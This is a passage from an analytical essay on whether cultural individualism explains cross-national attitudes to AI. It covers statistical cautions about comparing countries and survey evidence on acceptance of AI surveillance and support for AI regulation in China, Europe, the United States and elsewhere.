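Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured shared ancestry by how closely related countries' languages are. Shared ancestry explained a substantial part of the differences between countries in individualism and income per head. They found no clear evidence that geographic proximity also explained differences in individualism.

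They then created artificial data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other, but nations that were neighbours or had related languages resembled one another. An ordinary regression should find a false association in about 5 per cent of such data sets. It found one in up to 77 per cent when neighbours were very similar on both variables, and in up to 36 per cent when nations with related languages were very similar.

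The usual remedies worked badly. Controlling for continent still left a false positive rate of 35 per cent when neighbouring countries were similar, and hardly helped with shared ancestry. Accounting for how close each pair of countries is, both geographically and linguistically, worked better because the model could then allow for close pairs having similar results. Including linguistic closeness removed the excess false positives due to shared ancestry. Geographic closeness helped less, leaving a false positive rate of up to 23 per cent when neighbours were very similar.

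The problem also affects published research. Among 50 highly cited articles on cultural values, only 8 per cent included any attempt to deal with it. Claessens and colleagues reanalysed twelve published correlations between countries, and after the correction six were compatible with no association. They looked only at the simplest version of each finding, so the reanalysis does not refute the original papers, but it is a good reason to be wary of uncorrected results. Kiss and Rosa-García list several checks of their findings on democracy, but this correction is not among them.

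*Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) warns against automatically correcting for shared ancestry. Depending on what causes what, the correction may remove bias, improve precision, change nothing, reduce precision or introduce new bias. If English-speaking countries have similar attitudes to AI only because they inherited an individualist culture, ancestry is not a confounder, and correcting for it mainly discards useful variation in individualism. The correction is necessary if their attitudes are also similar because they read the same alarming news about AI. That seems likely, so a careful study would report b with and without the correction.

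### Why more respondents do not help

Even a survey of 48,340 people can leave the effect of individualism uncertain, because everyone in a country has the same individualism score and regime type. Interviewing another thousand Finns would make the Finnish average more precise, but it wouldn't show what Finns would think if their country were more collectivist.

A standard formula shows how little is gained:

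effective sample = respondents / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of respondents per country, and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between countries. Rice and Wu found a share of about 5 per cent after controls. At that share, 48,340 people in 47 countries are equivalent to about 920 independent respondents when comparing countries. Surveying ten times as many people in the same countries would raise this effective number to only about 940, while doubling the number of countries would double it.

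Tests that treat respondents from the same country as independent give p-values that are far too small. Pham and colleagues do this with their 4,006 respondents and report p < 0.0001 for the difference in approval between flawed and full democracies. But they compared only three countries with five. There are 56 ways to choose three countries out of eight, so even if the three flawed democracies had the three most positive publics, that would happen by chance once in 56 times. In a two-sided test this gives p ≈ 0.04, the smallest p-value possible with this split. Poland and Romania, two of the three flawed democracies, are also the poorest of the eight countries and the only ones whose whole territory was once communist, so democracy is one of several possible explanations.

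### Why two countries cannot isolate culture

Many studies of culture and AI compare only two countries, often the United States and China. These countries differ in individualism, but also in income, regime type, language, news media and the role of AI companies. Any one of these could account for the whole difference in attitudes. Statistical controls cannot separate them, because with only two countries, a regression line fits the two national averages exactly and leaves no variation for the controls to explain.

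Compared with the United States, average trust in AI is 1.2 points higher in China and 0.3 points lower in Japan. Dividing each difference by the difference in individualism between the same two countries gives the value of b that the pair would imply.

| Pair | Original Hofstede | Revised Hofstede | Newest index |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | −0.017 | −0.071 | −0.092 |
| United States and Japan | +0.007 | −0.150 | +0.150 |

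The estimates differ in both sign and size. The most extreme ones are too large to be plausible. An estimate of 0.15 per index point would mean that two countries 50 points apart differ by 7.5 points in trust, but the largest possible difference on the 1 to 7 scale is 6. Surveying more people in each country would make every number in the table more precise, but no more informative about culture.

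A two-country study can still show that two publics differ and test a step in one of the arguments, for example whether people who value personal control more also trust AI less. To attribute the difference to individualism, researchers need many countries in which individualism, income and regime type do not always go together. Rich collectivist countries and poor individualist ones are especially useful but rare.

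### A checklist for a sound regression

1. Before looking at the results, draw a diagram of what causes what, and mark each control as a confounder, a mediator or possibly both. Income is mainly a confounder. Regime type and experience with AI could be either.
2. Estimate b in steps, using the same countries throughout: first with no controls, then with income, then with regime type, and last with experience. If b changes sharply at one step, discuss both readings of that step.
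3. Use the logarithm of income, because an extra thousand euros a year changes much more in a poor country than in a rich one.
4. With about 40 countries, keep to about four predictors. Three or four education measures can usually become one.
5. Take experience with AI from a source other than the attitude survey, or at least correct both for agreement bias.
6. Publish the correlations between the predictors, so that readers can see how hard it was to separate them.
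7. Leave out each country in turn and report the lowest and highest b. Do the same for groups such as the Gulf states or the English-speaking countries.
8. Report b with and without a correction for related languages and geographic distance.
9. Repeat the analysis with a second individualism index and a second democracy index.
10. Report a confidence interval, and don't treat a non-significant b as proof that culture is irrelevant. With 42 countries and two controls, a study can reliably detect only partial correlations stronger than about 0.43.

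## Testing the claim on acceptance of AI surveillance

All four arguments imply that people in individualist countries will accept less AI surveillance than people in collectivist ones. Surveys that compare China with Western countries often find this. But a cultural explanation also has to account for why the gap is wide for some kinds of surveillance and close to zero for others, and why Americans are the more accepting group in one case.

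### Kinds of surveillance

An ordinary street camera records what happens. Face recognition identifies the people in the footage, message monitoring tracks what people write to each other, and scoring or prediction systems assess what they have done or might do. The state or a company can run any of these.

Opinions vary greatly with how the technology is used, even within one country. Biały and colleagues describe American survey results in which more than 80 per cent of people supported risk-assessment technology for emergencies such as hurricanes. Fewer than 45 per cent supported it for judging whether someone might commit a violent crime, and only 36 per cent for judging whether someone might break immigration law.

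Police face recognition also takes several forms. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), a British government study, lists three in England and Wales: searching a database for a face from an existing image, scanning passers-by live, and letting an officer check a particular person. Respondents who are asked only about "surveillance" have to imagine one of these systems, and people in China and Germany may well imagine different ones.

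### Traffic cameras with and without AI

Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by describing three traffic-camera systems and asking every participant to rate all of them, in varying order:

- **Conventional:** human operators watch the footage and report accidents.
- **AI-enhanced:** AI analyses the footage and detects accidents and violations, and officers act on what it finds.
- **AI with public shaming:** face recognition also identifies offenders, and a roadside screen shows their photos, names and ID details.

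The researchers received 720 online responses and kept 601, from 197 people in China, 201 in Europe and 203 in the United States. They excluded unfinished questionnaires and responses from people who lived elsewhere or took less than two and a half minutes. The table gives average acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for age and gender.

| System | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
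| Conventional | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI-enhanced | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

Acceptance of conventional cameras hardly differed between the three regions. Adding AI lowered acceptance by 0.93 points in Europe and 1.12 in the United States, but made practically no difference in China. Public shaming was the least popular system in all three, though only narrowly in China.

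Chinese participants thought AI cameras were about as useful and reliable for road safety as conventional ones, while Europeans and Americans thought they were less useful, less reliable, less transparent and riskier. The gap arose from Western participants' aversion to AI rather than Chinese participants' enthusiasm for it.

Agreement bias is an unlikely cause. Two of the four acceptance statements were negative, and a habit of agreeing would also have raised Chinese ratings of conventional cameras.

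The agreement on conventional cameras is less certain. Participants were recruited through online platforms and personal contacts, so they don't represent their countries. The questionnaire was available only in English and Chinese, so many Europeans answered in a foreign language, which tends to make countries look more alike. With about 200 people per region, the study could also have missed a true difference of roughly half a point. That would still be much smaller than the gaps of 1.04 and 1.30 points between China and the two Western regions on AI cameras.

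Wang and colleagues suggest that collectivist societies may come to treat surveillance as a collective good, while individualist ones put more weight on privacy and autonomy. But they inferred participants' individualism from the country where each had lived longest in the past decade, rather than measuring it, and they acknowledge that they did not examine the mechanism. Their "Europe" could include both Swedes and Greeks, although Sweden scores 76 on the newest individualism index and Greece scores 47, slightly below China's 49. A comparison of two or three places also can't separate the effect of culture from that of everything else that differs between them.

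The result for conventional cameras also fits this explanation poorly. China and the United States are 13 points apart on the newest index, which implies a b of −0.01 for conventional cameras and −0.10 for AI cameras. If Chinese participants saw surveillance in general as a collective good, they should have been more favorable than American participants to both kinds of camera.

A simpler reading is that people in the regions disagree more about AI than about surveillance. Adding AI to the cameras lowered acceptance by 1.17 points more in the United States than in China. In the 47-country study by Gillespie and colleagues, trust in AI was 1.2 points lower in the United States than in China, also on a 7-point scale. The questions differ, so the close match is partly luck. But if the gap over AI cameras mostly reflects a general gap in trust in AI, it adds little independent evidence for a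 cultural explanation, and income and experience with AI could explain it just as well.

### Face recognition in four countries

Earlier surveys of face recognition show that acceptance also depends on who runs the system. For *Between security and convenience*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) surveyed 6,633 people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in August and September 2019. They recruited people through more than 100 apps and mobile websites and matched the samples to each country's internet users by age, gender and region. The table covers the 92 per cent of respondents who had heard of face recognition.

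| Accept face recognition | China | United Kingdom | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| For government use | 51% | 42% | 37% | 38% |
| With central government as provider | 60% | 47% | 35% | 37% |
| With private companies as provider | 17% | 20% | 30% | 15% |

People in China are the most accepting in every row except the last, where Americans are. The autonomy argument does not predict this exception, because a company's cameras threaten personal autonomy too. The institutional-trust argument does not predict it either, unless collectivists trust only the state. The common-good argument fits better, since a government can claim to act for the whole group and a company usually can't.

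Individualism does not explain the differences among the three Western countries. Britain and Germany are one point apart on the newest index but 12 points apart in general acceptance. Germany, the least accepting of the three, is also the least individualist on Hofstede's original index. Any association between individualism and acceptance in this survey therefore depends on the data from China.

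Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Recognition*, used the same survey to examine what people expected the technology to do. A similar share expected it to increase security in China (62 per cent) and in the other countries (54 to 64 per cent). Chinese respondents were much more likely to expect more convenience (65 per cent, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in the West) and much less likely to expect more surveillance (27 per cent, compared with 52 to 62 per cent).

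These answers do not fit the common-good argument well, because the Chinese respondents mostly expected a convenient technology that would take little from them, rather than a sacrifice for the group. They may also care more about privacy than their high acceptance suggests. Kostka and colleagues cite a study of 6,100 Chinese citizens in which 83 per cent wanted more control over their data and 75 per cent wanted the option to use traditional identification instead of face recognition.

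A newer survey includes Taiwan, a democracy that is very collectivist on Hofstede's original index. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

*International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr, 2026) reports how appropriate people found six police uses of AI: live face recognition, border surveillance, monitoring of public spaces, automated searches for evidence, identifying suspects by combining data, and predicting crime. Support varied between countries. People who saw more benefits in AI in general were more supportive, and trust in institutions and worries about security also mattered. Jungherr concludes that views of AI policing are "not just privacy attitudes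 in disguise". The analysis did not include individualism, but it supports the interpretation of the traffic study that opinions of AI surveillance largely reflect opinions of AI.

### State surveillance across 50 countries

A test of individualism needs many more countries, and the World Values Survey has them. Between 2017 and 2021 it asked random samples in 49 countries, more than 70,000 people in all, whether their government should have the right to do three things:

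- keep people under video surveillance in public areas
- monitor all e-mails and other information exchanged on the internet
- collect information about anyone in the country without their knowledge

None of the questions mentions AI or companies, so they can only test whether culture affects acceptance of state surveillance in general.

Kostka and colleagues reported that 43 per cent of Chinese respondents said the government should "definitely" have the right to use video surveillance, compared with 35 per cent in the United Kingdom, 26 per cent in Germany and 23 per cent in the United States. These differences cast doubt on the agreement that Wang and colleagues found, and the samples are better than those in the traffic study. However, counting only the strongest answer can exaggerate differences, and people may accept a camera that catches speeding drivers without wanting the state to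 film every public square. The British figure is also closer to the Chinese figure than to the American one, although Britain is the most individualist of the four countries on the newest index.

*Attitudes Towards Science, Technology, and Surveillance in 49 Countries* (2021), an analysis published as a blog post, combined the three questions into an index. Support for surveillance was lower in more democratic countries, but democracy accounted for only 10 per cent of the variation between national averages (a correlation of about −0.32). If people under authoritarian rule hide their opposition, the true link would be even weaker. Goldstein-Greenwood, in *A Multilevel Analysis*, found tentative evidence in 47 countries that people express less opposition to surveillance when someone besides the interviewer can hear them.

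Economic growth over the previous decade explained slightly more, at 15 per cent. Support was higher in countries that had grown faster, perhaps because people trust governments under which they have become richer. Culture could also be an indirect cause, because poorer countries tend to be both more collectivist and faster-growing. The analysis did not include an individualism index, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

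Jin, Guo and Lu (2024) come closest to the necessary test in *Comparing public support for digital surveillance policies in 50 countries*. They used World Values Survey data on 75,721 respondents to compare cultural, institutional and informational explanations of support for video and internet surveillance. Their multilevel model separates differences between people from differences between countries. The effects of culture held for both kinds of surveillance and at different levels of political trust. The effects of institutions depended on how much people trusted the political system, and the effects of information differed between the two kinds of surveillance.

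This is the best evidence that culture matters here, since it doesn't depend on China alone and takes political trust into account. But culture is broader than individualism, and the effect may be small even if it is consistent. The evidence also covers only 50 countries.

A direct test would use an individualism index, add trust in government to the usual controls, and report results for cameras and messages separately. The data are available. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue entry from a network of survey organisations, lists 1,223 responses to the camera question from Taiwan alone. Comparing each person's answers on cameras and messages would also remove most of any bias from a tendency to agree with survey questions, and show whether individualists object more to the more intrusive kind of surveillance.

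### Testing culture against its rivals

Familiarity with surveillance, fear of crime, state media and trust in government could each explain why Chinese respondents accept more surveillance than Western respondents do. Collectivist democracies and individualist countries with many cameras help to separate these explanations from culture.

| Explanation | Acceptance in collectivist democracies | Acceptance in individualist countries with many cameras |
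|---|---|---|
| Culture | High | Low |
| Familiarity | High only where the technology is common | High |
| Fear of crime | High only where people fear crime | High only where people fear crime |
| Trust in government | High only where trust is high | High only where trust is high |
| State media | Lower than in China | Lower than in China |

Culture predicts acceptance fairly well in the first type of country. Ipsos' *Global citizens OK with government use of AI and facial recognition* reports that, among 19,106 adults surveyed in 26 countries in 2019, 24 per cent of Germans and 23 per cent of Britons wanted a total ban on government use of these technologies, compared with 9 per cent of South Koreans and 6 per cent of Peruvians. Neither South Korea nor Peru has a state media system like China's. However, people who reject a total ban may still want strict limits. South Koreans are also unusually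 relaxed about AI in general, unlike the equally collectivist Greeks.

British attitudes are harder to explain by culture. In Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, 64 per cent of the British public supported government plans for 40 more vans with live face recognition, and 17 per cent opposed them. When asked to choose, 53 per cent would give up some privacy in public spaces to help the police catch more criminals, while 24 per cent put privacy first. In the 2019 survey, only 39 per cent of Britons accepted face recognition in public. The two surveys used different samples in different years, but the newer question also said that the vans would look for wanted criminals. The 25-point difference between the two British results is more than twice the 11-point gap between China and Britain in 2019, so stating a purpose may matter more than nationality.

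Familiarity with cameras explains little of the difference between countries in acceptance of face recognition. Kostka and colleagues cite 15.3 surveillance cameras per 100 people in the United States, 14.4 in China, 7.5 in the United Kingdom and 6.3 in Germany. The United States has slightly more cameras per person than China and about twice as many as the United Kingdom, but Americans accept face recognition about as much as the British do. Frequent exposure to face recognition in public was associated with lower acceptance in Germany, but not significantly associated with acceptance in the other three countries.

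Using the technology by choice may matter more. In China and the United States, people who often used face recognition privately, such as on their phones, were more accepting of it, and using it on phones was most common in China. But people who like the technology are also more likely to use it. Wang and colleagues suggest familiarity as one reason the three regions agree on conventional cameras, which have long been on their roads. This is plausible, and if familiarity also affects views of AI cameras, Western opposition to them should fade as they spread. We would not expect that if the opposition came from culture, which changes slowly.

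**Fear of crime** was lowest in China, where 59 per cent of respondents were concerned about it in 2019, compared with 67 per cent in Germany and 74 per cent in both Britain and the United States. When Steinacker and colleagues took other attitudes into account, people concerned about crime were no more likely to accept face recognition in any of the four countries. People concerned about terrorism were more likely to accept it in the three Western countries, but not significantly so in China. Fear can therefore help to explain who accepts surveillance within a Western country, and Jungherr's results on policing agree, but it can't explain why acceptance is higher in China.

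**Trust in government** predicts acceptance better than individualism does. In China 61 per cent said they trusted government institutions a lot, compared with 23 per cent in Germany and 10 per cent in Britain and the United States. *Under big brother's watchful eye* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2023) found that people who trusted government institutions were generally more willing to accept face recognition in public. Trust also explains why Chinese respondents were much more willing to accept it from the central government than from private companies. But fear of speaking openly probably inflates both reported trust and reported acceptance in China, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

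Trust also does not explain the differences among Western countries. Germans were more than twice as likely as Britons to trust their government a lot, but less likely to accept face recognition. *Face Recognition* (2024) cites a study in which Americans accepted the tracking of citizens more than Britons and Australians did, despite trusting the police less.

State media may be one source of that trust. In *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) points out that surveillance is prominent in China, while people elsewhere often think of surveillance as secret. *Reassurance and pride* (2026) analysed 8,096 posts by government and state-media accounts about two Chinese camera networks, Skynet and Sharp Eyes, to see how the state justifies them. Kostka and colleagues write that Chinese media have presented face recognition as a way to catch corrupt local officials.

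These sources show what the state tells people, but not whether it persuades them. Some survey answers are consistent with persuasion. Only 13 per cent of Chinese respondents believed that their government had used surveillance against its own citizens in a negative way, and half said they didn't know. In the other countries, 41 to 54 per cent believed this of their government. But Chinese respondents could also have given these answers out of caution. A better test would compare Chinese people who rely on state media with similar people who don't, or tell a random half of respondents about the tracking of Uighurs before asking for their opinion.

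### How far the cultural explanation survives

Trust in government is an alternative explanation only if it has causes other than culture. If collectivism makes people trust the state, trust is a mediator, and its effect on acceptance of surveillance is partly an effect of culture. But Pitlik and Rode found low confidence in the state in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, where many countries are collectivist. Something else, such as rapid growth, state media or guarded answers, must therefore help explain high trust in the Chinese government, so the effect of trust can't all be attributed to culture.

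The evidence for a cultural explanation is strongest for surveillance by the state, given the results from Jin and colleagues and the low support for a ban in South Korea and Peru. For AI cameras and face recognition in particular, the evidence comes mainly from China, where trust in government and enthusiasm for AI explain the results at least as well as culture does. For surveillance by companies, the American and Chinese answers contradict the cultural explanation. Culture may thus contribute modestly to acceptance of state surveillance, but no study has yet shown a negative b for AI surveillance that remains after controlling for regime type and trust in government.

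Repeating the traffic study in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan would be a good next step, with the state running the cameras in half of the descriptions and a company running them in the other half. The cultural explanation would be much more convincing if South Koreans and Taiwanese accepted AI cameras from both operators as readily as Chinese participants did, and the Japanese were closer to Americans, as the newest index would predict. If their answers instead varied with their trust in each operator, individualism would add little to the explanation.

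## Testing the claim on support for regulating AI

All four arguments predict a negative b for surveillance. For regulation, the autonomy and institutional-trust arguments predict a positive b and the other two predict a negative one, so the sign of b is more informative here.

The link between individualism and support for regulation may differ between wanting any rules at all, wanting strict ones and wanting the government to write them. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, for example, Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation but had the weakest preference for putting safety ahead of innovation.

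### A choice experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg asked the same 14,239 people all these questions in December 2025, using online panels with at least 2,000 respondents in each country. They chose countries that differ in region, regime type, income and importance in AI. They did not measure individualism, so testing the cultural explanation requires comparing their results with the published scores.

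Most of their evidence comes from a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages with several features and the researchers vary the features at random. It resembles asking people to choose between pairs of flats that differ in rent, size and location. Nobody has to say how much location matters to them, because their choices reveal it. Here the packages were proposals for regulating AI, and one choice looked like this:

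| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop them | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where they would apply | National level | International level |

Respondents picked one of two proposals and then rated both from 1 to 7. Each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, with new random features every time. A single choice is hard to interpret, since someone who picks a proposal for national safety rules made by governments may like any of those features. But across all 256,302 proposals, those aimed at safety had the same mix of rule-makers and levels as those aimed at innovation, so if people chose the safety proposals more often, the aim must be the reason.

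Participants chose about 56 per cent of the proposals aimed at safety and 44 per cent of those aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of pairs. In the remaining pairs, the figures imply that participants chose safety about 61 per cent of the time. The other features mattered much less. Participants preferred governments to technology firms, and international rules to national ones, by about 3 points each.

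The ratings are less reliable than the choices for comparing countries. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to different habits of answering. Carelessness is another concern, since 39 per cent of all respondents, and 53 per cent of those in India, failed a check that told them to ignore a question about news and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Excluding these people made the preferences slightly stronger but did not change the overall results.

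The table shows each country's individualism score and results. The last three columns give the gap, in percentage points, between how often people chose one kind of proposal and the other. An asterisk marks gaps that could be due to chance.

| Country | Original Hofstede | Newest index | Support for regulation (1 to 7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
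|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20 | 49 | 5.59 | 1* | 10 | −4 |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 69 | 5.54 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| United States | 91 | 62 | 5.40 | 17 | 3 | 0* |
| Germany | 67 | 68 | 5.30 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| Brazil | 38 | 52 | 5.28 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| South Africa | 65 | 48 | 5.07 | 14 | −3* | 7 |
| India | 48 | 39 | 4.77 | 3* | 2* | 5 |

With only seven countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 in either direction to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The correlation with individualism is that strong for one of the four attitudes.

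| Attitude | Correlation with original Hofstede | Correlation with newest index |
|---|---|---|
| Support for regulation | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Safety over innovation | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Government over firms | −0.15 | 0.31 |
| International over national | 0.30 | −0.11 |

### Whether people want rules

Average support for regulation was well above the midpoint of 4 on the 7-point scale in all seven countries. The newest index predicts the order of six of them quite well, with Britain, the United States and Germany near the top and South Africa and India at the bottom. It implies a slope (b) of 0.016, so a country 50 index points more individualist than another would score about 0.8 points higher on support for regulation.

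China is the exception, ranking fifth in individualism but first in support. Without China the correlation would be 0.91, which is significant even for six countries, but without India it would be only 0.31. The seven averages are therefore at most weak evidence that b is positive. The original index provides no such evidence, because it scores China far below the rest.

China's lead also depends on how one scores the answers. Answers varied much less in China than elsewhere (a standard deviation of 1.00, compared with 1.97 in India), so most people there probably agreed without going to extremes. When Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for individual differences such as age, education, knowledge of AI and perceived risk, Britain had the highest average support and China came fifth. When they counted everyone who agreed at all, with the same adjustments, China was ahead of Britain again. In the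 autonomy argument, culture affects support through perceived risk, so the adjusted ranking is not necessarily the fairer test of culture.

The low figure for India could partly reflect careless answers, because random answers average 4. If half of the Indians who failed the attention check had answered at random, the others would have averaged about 5.0. The Indian and South African figures are also less precise than the rest. Few people with little education took part in those countries, so some of them are weighted more than 16 times as heavily as the average respondent. This makes each sample about as precise as an unweighted one of 300 people.

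Agreement bias cannot explain the low support in India and South Africa, because it would have raised agreement with a statement in favour of regulation.

India also stands out in University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the full report on the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues. Overall, 70 per cent agreed that AI needs regulation, 17 per cent disagreed and 13 per cent were unsure. India, at 48 per cent, was the only country without a majority in favour, while the others ranged from 57 per cent in the United Arab Emirates to 86 per cent in Finland. The Indian figure may be too high, because university graduates were heavily overrepresented in that sample, and better-educated people were more supportive of regulation in the seven-country survey.

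Support for regulation is also more stable than trust. In the 17 countries that the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed in 2022 and 2024, support was 71 per cent both times, while willingness to rely on AI fell. The 47 national averages, with the controls that Kiss and Rosa-García used for trust, would allow a much better test of the cultural explanation than seven averages do.

### How strict the rules should be

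The choice between safety and innovation is the experiment's closest measure of how strict people want regulation to be, though people can also want mild rules that protect safety. Individualism predicts this preference better than any other in the experiment. On both indices, people in more individualist countries had a clearly stronger preference for safety. The correlation with the newest index is 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.98.

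This fits poorly with the common-good argument, which predicts that collectivists will be the keenest on protection from a shared danger. The preference for safety was too small to be statistically significant in China, and it narrowly missed significance in India. Both results become significant if every respondent counts equally, so some preference probably exists in both countries. But the confidence interval for China rules out a gap of more than about 3 points, compared with 22 in Britain.

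Income explains the pattern almost as well as individualism does. The three high-income countries prefer safety most strongly, and among the four poorer countries the correlation between this preference and the newest individualism index is only 0.39. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may be more interested in growth from technology because both countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of development.

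Regime type fits the results even better. In the V-Dem classification that Lundgren and Tallberg used, China is a closed autocracy, India an electoral autocracy, Brazil an electoral democracy, and the other four countries liberal democracies. The preference for safety rises in that order, from 1 point in China to 3 in India, 9 in Brazil and between 14 and 22 in the liberal democracies. If regime type were irrelevant, this order would arise by chance once in 210 times, but that figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the pattern was noticed only after the results were in.

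South Africa and China are the most useful pair for distinguishing the two explanations. They differ by only one point on the newest individualism index but by 13 points in their preference for safety. The original index would account for that difference, since South Africa scores 65 on it, but that score describes the white minority. However, seven countries are too few to estimate the effects of culture, income and regime type together.

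Opinions of existing rules follow the same pattern, as people in more individualist countries tend to be less satisfied with them. The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked people whether they agreed with four statements, such as that there are enough safeguards to make people comfortable with AI. In advanced economies, 37 per cent thought current rules and safeguards were sufficient, compared with 55 per cent in emerging ones. Across the 11 countries in the earlier table of individualism scores, average satisfaction with the rules correlates at −0.86 with the newest index and at −0.60 with the original one, which is right at the threshold.

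That is weak evidence that they want stricter rules. Across the same 11 countries, satisfaction with the rules correlates at 0.96 with trust in AI, so the two questions almost certainly measure much the same thing. Many people probably answered from a general feeling about AI, since only 17 per cent were aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. Awareness ranged from 5 per cent in the Czech Republic to 49 per cent in China.

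Some answers are also hard to reconcile. In Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, majorities agreed that AI needs regulation, and majorities also agreed that AI is already regulated too much. A few people may hold both views because they want different rules, but agreement bias is a more likely explanation for most of the overlap.

Culture might show more clearly in what people want AI regulation to protect than in whether they support it. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), from a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, describes an April 2025 survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Respondents chose the three aspects of life they thought AI regulation should protect most.

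Human rights came first in all six countries. Denmark and the Netherlands, two of the more individualist countries, put national security above economic well-being, while the other four did the reverse. This is not what one would expect if individualism shaped these priorities, because individualist publics would then stress personal rights and collectivist ones the nation or tradition. Religious beliefs and local traditions ranked low everywhere, but people chose them more often in Brazil, South Africa and the United States. Protecting innovation was most popular in Japan, South Africa and the United States. Neither of these groups of countries is recognisably individualist or collectivist.

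### Who should make the rules

If the argument from distrust of the state is right, individualist publics should prefer almost anyone to the government. In the experiment, British, German and American respondents all preferred government authorities to technology firms. Americans, the most individualist public on the original index, preferred them by 3 points. Brazil was the only country where respondents significantly preferred firms, and both indices rate it as much less individualist than the United States.

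China had by far the strongest preference for government, while India and South Africa had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private rule-makers where the state is less able to govern complex technology. That explanation fits Brazil and South Africa and doesn't involve individualism. Preferences also varied with the use of AI being regulated. Respondents overall were indifferent between governments and firms for AI in the workplace, but preferred governments by 5 points for policing and 3 points for warfare.

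Among combinations of these features, the most popular was safety rules made by governments at the international level, which Lundgren and Tallberg compare to the EU's AI Act. The least popular was innovation rules made by firms at the national level, which they compare to current American policy. Chinese respondents most liked national rules made by the government, whether these served safety or innovation. That may explain their unusual answers, since people who think of regulation as the state steering AI, for growth as much as for protection, can want a lot of it without caring much about putting safety first.

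Asking about each rule-maker separately gives a much less clear picture. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found majorities for all five options:

- international law, 76 per cent
- joint regulation by industry, government and existing regulators, 71 per cent
- the government or existing regulators alone, 69 per cent
- the industry itself, 65 per cent
- a new independent regulator for AI, 64 per cent

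At least 60 per cent supported international law in every country, including China. People can welcome international rules and still choose national ones when they have to pick, so this is consistent with the experiment. Likewise, AlgoSoc found that people in all six of its countries opposed letting companies develop AI without government restrictions, and wanted the government to decide when AI is safe. They also agreed that only high-risk systems need regulation.

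The institutional-trust argument is instead about whether collectivists have more confidence in their institutions. Poushter and colleagues asked people in 25 countries, not including China, whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent had at least some trust in their own country, 53 per cent in the EU, 37 per cent in the United States and 27 per cent in China. The table shows the ten countries with individualism scores.

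| Country | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
| South Korea | 55% | 53% | 58% | 21% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Italy | 37% | 42% | 32% | 33% |
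| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| **Correlation with newest index** | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.87 | −0.69 |

Trust in one's own country to regulate AI is practically unrelated to individualism, with a correlation of 0.01 with the original index. India fits the institutional-trust argument, but Germans come second in the table, and Nigerians trust the EU, the United States and China far more than Nigeria.

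Politics explains these answers better. In most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54 per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican did so in the spring of 2025, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Americans as a whole trusted the EU to regulate AI about as much as they trusted their own country.

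The strong correlation for trust in the United States is probably not about AI either, because people appear to be judging the country rather than its AI policy. In Turkey, 57 per cent of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. Poushter and colleagues found the same kind of gap in every other country outside the United States. A researcher who asked only about American regulation could easily mistake opinions of the United States for an effect of culture.

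### Trusting AI and wanting rules for it

Among the individuals Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, trust barely predicted support for regulating AI. Support correlated at only 0.04 with trust in technology companies, 0.06 with trust in government, and 0.11 with perceived risk. The institutional-trust argument relies on a version of the idea that people who trust AI see less need to regulate it, and these correlations give that idea little support.

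One reason is that people can trust a technology partly because it is regulated. Most airline passengers trust the plane, for example, and few would want to abolish safety inspections. The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked whether assurances such as monitoring, human oversight and laws on responsible use would make people more willing to trust an AI system. On average, 83 per cent said yes. The figure was lowest in Japan, where trust in AI is low, and joint highest in Nigeria, where trust is high.

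The same researchers compared predictors of individuals' trust in AI. Belief that current safeguards are sufficient, combined with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI, had a coefficient of 0.62. The coefficients were smaller for expected benefits (0.23), knowledge of AI (0.11) and concern about risks (−0.08). These are associations from a single survey, so the influence could also run the other way, with people who like AI assuming that someone has made it safe.

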